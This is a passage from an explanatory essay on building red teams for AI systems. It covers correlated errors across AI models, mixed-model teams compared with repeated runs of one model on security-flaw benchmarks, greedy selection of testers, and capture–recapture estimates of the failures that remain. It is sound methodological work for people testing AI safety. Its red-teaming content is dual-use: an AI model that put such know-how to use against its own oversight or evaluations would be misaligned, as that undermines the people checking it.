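When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. But choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that the most capable combinations of models may be the least diverse, and advises developers to measure similarity again whenever a model is updated.

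These percentages do not translate directly into coverage. Two models that both fail an exam question can still choose different wrong answers, but there is no such difference between two testers who miss the same failure. A red team mainly needs to know how often both miss, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out. Their results give reason to doubt that five brands of model amount to five independent testers, but they do not show how much a second brand would find.

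Models' shared mistakes matter more directly for judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because shared mistakes were marked correct. In the first PersonaTeaming experiment, GPT-4o judged its own replies, so it may have passed some unsafe ones that a different model or a person would have caught.

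### Four models or four runs of the best one

Copies of one AI model have the same knowledge and habits, so they are much closer to the clones in Hong and Page's theorem than any group of human candidates could be. But they do not repeat each other exactly, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, and a small early difference can lead two runs to take different approaches. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), one model took 98 different routes in 100 attacks on the same target.

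Running the same model repeatedly helps only with flaws it has some chance of finding. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, four independent runs have a 76% chance of finding it. If the model cannot recognise the flaw, the developer needs a different model or a person. Because repetition alone can find more flaws, a fair test of mixing models has to compare a mixed team with the same number of runs of the best single model.

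In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) come closest to this. They gave ten small, cheap models the source code of eight real software projects containing 95 known security flaws, and ran each model four times. Another model checked whether each report described the right flaw. The table shows the number of flaws that teams of four runs found when the models also received a short briefing on the code.

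| Four runs | Flaws found, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, four times | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, four times | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, four times | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, four times | 56 |
| One run of each (average) | 68 |

The mixed team found three more flaws than the best model did in four runs, even though three of its members were weaker. It found about eight more than the four single-model teams did on average. The benefit of mixing is larger for a developer that does not know in advance which model is best, and fairly small for one that does. Even the three-flaw advantage is uncertain, because the researchers picked the four leading models after seeing the results.

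Mixing models looked better on cost. Twelve runs split between three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna cost $128. This saving is rarely available with human testers, because twelve people cost more to employ than four.

Repeating runs of the same model also helped, since one run found on average only 68% of the flaws that four runs found. But a model's runs agreed with each other more than independent attempts would have, even after the researchers adjusted for the model's strength and the difficulty of each flaw. This would be expected if each model has its own blind spots, and it fits the variance result that a second tester of the same type adds less than expected.

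In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested a wider range of models, including some of the strongest then available, on one program whose flaws were not yet public. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and software tools twice and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 160 (60%) in its two runs, and 38 (14%) were each found by only one model.

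These figures may overstate the benefit of mixing models, because they compare two runs of one model with 48 runs across all the models. More runs of the best model would have found more flaws. It averaged 121 flaws per run, so its second run added about 39 new ones, whereas an exact clone would have added none. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found by either run were found by both. Before buying access to a second model, a developer could cheaply run its own model twice to see where it falls in that range. If the two runs overlap by 83%, a third is unlikely to add much.

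AI agents may reach this limit sooner when repairing flaws than when finding them. In *PatchIsland* (2026), most agents had stopped producing new repairs by their fifth run, while a mixture of agents repaired up to 87 flaws.

Using different models may help more than giving one model different instructions, as Nogueira and colleagues found with AI-written programs. Nobody has run the equivalent test for red teaming. It would compare one model playing four personas, four models without personas, and one model run repeatedly without a persona, with the same number of attempts for each setup.

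In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models together still missed 11 of the 95 flaws in forty runs, and nine of those 11 were in C programs. Stronger models might well find them. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding such flaws, and its own system had discovered every flaw in the benchmark. The benchmark therefore contains no flaws that only a person has found, so it cannot show what a developer would lose by replacing varied people with varied models.

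## Choosing red teamers by what they add

An employer does not have to guess which professions, nationalities or AI models will find different failures. It can measure this with a pilot task and choose the team from the results:

1. Give every candidate the same system, instructions and number of hours, and have them work alone.
2. Merge reports of the same failure and record who found it.
3. Pick the candidate who found the most failures.
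4. Add the candidate with the most finds that the team lacks, and repeat until the team is full.

An employer that already has a team can give its members the same task and start at step 4 with their combined list. If candidates cost different amounts, it can divide each person's number of new finds by the cost of hiring that person. Computer scientists call this kind of method greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain each time and never revises an earlier choice.

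Suppose the pilot system has 20 failures and four people apply.

| Candidate | Failures found | Number found alone | Added to A's finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–10 | 10 | – |
| B | 1–9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 17–20 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 9–16 | 8 | 6 |

The two top scorers, A and B, find 10 failures between them, and A would find all 10 without B. The greedy method picks A and D, who find 16. If there is a third post, it goes to C, who has the lowest score, and the team then finds all 20 failures. The three top scorers would find only 16.

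Weighting failures by severity can change the choice. Suppose failures 17–20 are wrong drug doses and the rest are embarrassing jokes. If a dose error counts as much as two jokes, C adds 8 points to A's total and D adds 6, so C is hired second. If a dose error counts as much as five jokes, C is hired first. The employer should set these weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it could adjust them to favour a candidate it already likes.

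### How close the greedy team comes to the best team

The greedy method can miss the best team. Suppose a system has 12 failures. One specialist finds failures 1–6, another finds 7–12, and a generalist finds 3–10. With two posts to fill, the method picks the generalist first and then either specialist, for a total of 10 failures, while the two specialists together would have found all 12.

For a fixed team size, the greedy team always finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible team would find. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) cite this guarantee in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, their study of how to select teams.

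The proof is short. Suppose the best possible team has *k* members. At any stage, those *k* people could together supply everything that the greedy team still needs to match their total. At least one of them could therefore supply 1/*k* of the gap. The greedy method adds someone who contributes at least that much, so each choice leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the previous gap. After *k* choices,

remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × best possible total,

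and (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Small teams have a slightly better guarantee, which is 75% for two people and 67% for five.

The proof assumes that a new member never reduces the team's total and that what a person adds never increases as the team grows. Merged lists of failures meet both conditions, with or without severity weights. Joint problem solving may not meet them, because a tester who can extract half of an account number may add nothing until a colleague extracts the other half.

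The guarantee also assumes that everyone costs the same. If costs differ, choosing by new finds per dollar can produce a team far worse than the best one available. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a two-item example. In hiring terms, suppose the budget is $10,000. One candidate charges $100 and finds two failures, and the other charges $10,000 and finds 100. The first finds twice as many per dollar and gets the job, which leaves too little money for the second, so the team finds two failures instead of 100. Tang and colleagues prove that if the employer compares the team chosen this way with the best single candidate it can afford, and takes whichever finds more, it will find at least 40.5% as many failures as the best team within the budget.

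An employer choosing from a small pool doesn't need the greedy method's guarantee, because a computer can check every possible team. Thirty applicants, for example, can form only 142,506 different teams of five. The greedy method is more useful for choosing from thousands of people or for hiring one person at a time.

### Why a better individual test is not enough

Kleinberg and Raghu prove that no test score, even one that rewards originality as well as the number of finds, can guarantee a team close to the best. They define a team's value as the number of distinct items its members cover, which for a red team is the number of distinct failures. An employer therefore can't rely on a better test to avoid comparing lists.

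Their proof uses candidates who each know almost everything about one subject. Suppose a team will have five members, each subject contains six failures, and each candidate finds five of the six in their subject. For any rule that scores people on their individual results, there is a pool of ten applicants in which the five highest scorers all know the same subject. Together they find six failures. The other five applicants know five different subjects and would find 25. The rule fails even if it uses exactly which failures a person found, because each person's score doesn't depend on who else is on the team.

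This is a worst case, and an ordinary score may do reasonably well in an ordinary pool.

Individual scores work better when only the team's most serious find matters, for example when a developer wants to know the worst thing an attacker could do. Kleinberg and Raghu show that an employer should then score people on "potential", the best result a person is expected to get in several attempts. Suppose ten steady testers always find a failure with a severity of 1.1, and ten erratic ones each have a 10% chance of finding one with a severity of 10. The steady testers have the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but the worst failure the erratic team finds has an expected severity of 6.5. Choosing people by this score is only guaranteed to achieve at least about a thirtieth of the best possible result, though the guarantee holds for teams of any size.

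### Estimating how many failures remain

The lists from a pilot can also give an estimate of how many failures nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of deer in a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the marked deer are probably about a quarter of the population. This method is called capture–recapture. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how software researchers apply it to inspections, where a defect that two people find is like a deer caught twice. The simplest formula is

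estimated total = first tester's finds × second tester's finds / overlap.

The table applies it to three pairs from the example with 20 failures.

| Pair | Overlap | Estimated total | Found by the pair | Apparent coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| A and D | 2 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 80% |
| B and D | 1 | 72 | 16 | 22% | 80% |

A and B appear to have found everything, although they have found only half. A and D have found far more, but their results make the system look far less thoroughly tested. A developer relying on these estimates would stop testing after seeing the results from A and B, but continue after seeing those from A and D.

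The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the testers find failures independently. In fact,

estimated total = true total × share both would find if independent / share both find.

A finds 50% of the failures and B finds 45%, so if their findings were independent, they would have 22.5% in common. They actually have 45% in common, so the estimated total is half the true total. The estimate is too low when the covariance in Littlewood and colleagues' model is positive and too high when it is negative.

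Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who notify the other registers. The registers then share more cases than independent registers would, so the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two alone cannot show whether they depend on each other.

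Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture–recapture on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, most evaluations also recommend the jackknife, but experience of using these methods in practice is needed.

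For two testers, the simplest jackknife estimate is the number of failures found plus half the number that only one tester found. For A and D this gives 16 + 14/2 = 23, much closer to 20 than the first estimate. For A and B it gives 10 + 1/2 = 10.5. A better formula thus barely improves the estimate for a pair of similar testers, because their lists contain almost no evidence of what they both missed.

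Adding a different source of information can help much more. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from the logs. With two similar logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, based on the state the agents left the system in, raised this to 269.

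A red team can do the same by bringing in someone who works differently before deciding that testing is complete. If that person mostly finds failures the team already knows about, the developer has better evidence of coverage than overlap between two similar testers could provide. The estimate still leaves out failures that none of the testers could have found, such as insults in a language nobody on the team reads. And if the developer repairs the system between sessions, the testers are no longer sampling the same set of failures.

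### What a pilot cannot predict

A pilot measures what people add when testing one system, and the next system may fail in different ways. The choice of pilot system can also favour certain candidates. Planting failures in it makes scoring easy, but Briand and colleagues cite an argument that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. An older version of the developer's own chatbot would contain natural failures, but the developer knows only about those that earlier testers or users reported. If it credits only these known failures, it will favour candidates who resemble the people who reported them. It should therefore also check and count any new failures that candidates find.

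Luck is a larger problem when the pilot is short. Suppose the current team misses ten failures, and 20 equally good candidates each have a 20% chance of finding each one. Candidates would add two finds on average, but the best result among the 20 would average about 4.5 by chance. The employer would hire someone who seemed to add more than twice as much as the average candidate but would probably add two on the next system. The employer could detect this by running two pilot tasks, choosing people on the results of one and checking their added finds on the other.

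A red teamer's added finds also change after hiring, because colleagues teach each other their best attacks. This may make each of them more able, but it also makes their finds overlap more, and a varied team may become much more uniform within months. An employer can check by occasionally having everyone test the same system alone and comparing their lists of finds again.

### An experiment that would test team composition

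The pilot procedure lets an employer choose red teamers without knowing why they find different problems. An employer would need a controlled experiment to learn whether a particular difference between people, such as profession or nationality, leads them to find different problems.

Researchers could give candidates a pilot task and select eight nurses, eight lawyers, eight linguists and eight security engineers with similar scores. They would then draw lots within each profession. Four of the nurses would form an all-nurse team, and the other four would each join a different mixed team. The other professions would be split the same way, giving four single-profession teams and four mixed ones. Both sets of teams would contain the same number of people from each profession, with about the same ability.

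Everyone would then spend the same number of hours working alone on a new system, and the researchers would merge each team's lists. Each person would belong to only one team, so the teams would not overlap as they did in the learning-style studies. Repeating the experiment with teams whose members can talk to each other would show whether discussion increases or reduces any benefit of mixing.

The judges should not know who wrote a report or which team that person was on. They have to decide which reports describe real failures and which describe the same failure, and a judge who expects mixed teams to do better might count two reports of one failure as two failures. The judges should assess all the reports together, in random order, before the researchers sort them by team. Some reports would still reveal their author's profession, so the researchers could have a second panel judge a sample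 of reports rewritten to hide it.

The main result would be the number of distinct, confirmed failures per hour. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure for automated attacks. It also covers how severe the failures are, whether they recur in repeated trials, and how many in a sample experts judge to be false reports. All of these measures would suit human teams too.

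Littlewood and colleagues' model implies that, when people work alone, mixed teams should on average do at least as well as the average single-profession team. The experiment would show how large the difference is, and whether mixed teams beat the best single profession. If all-nurse teams found the most failures, an employer would have a reason to hire more nurses. A further set of teams, chosen from the pilot results by the greedy method, would show whether choosing people by the new failures they add works better than mixing professions.

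The same design could test nationality among people who share a profession and speak the same languages. It could also test cognitive diversity directly, by grouping people according to how much the problems they found in a pilot overlapped. If that grouping predicted coverage and nationality did not, employers would do better to choose red teamers by their pilot results than by their nationality.

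The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose single-profession teams find 20 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% advantage for mixed teams, researchers would need about 25 teams of each kind, or 200 people in teams of four. Detecting a 10% advantage would take almost 800 people, which is far more than most developers employ as testers but about a third of the number who took part in the red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023.
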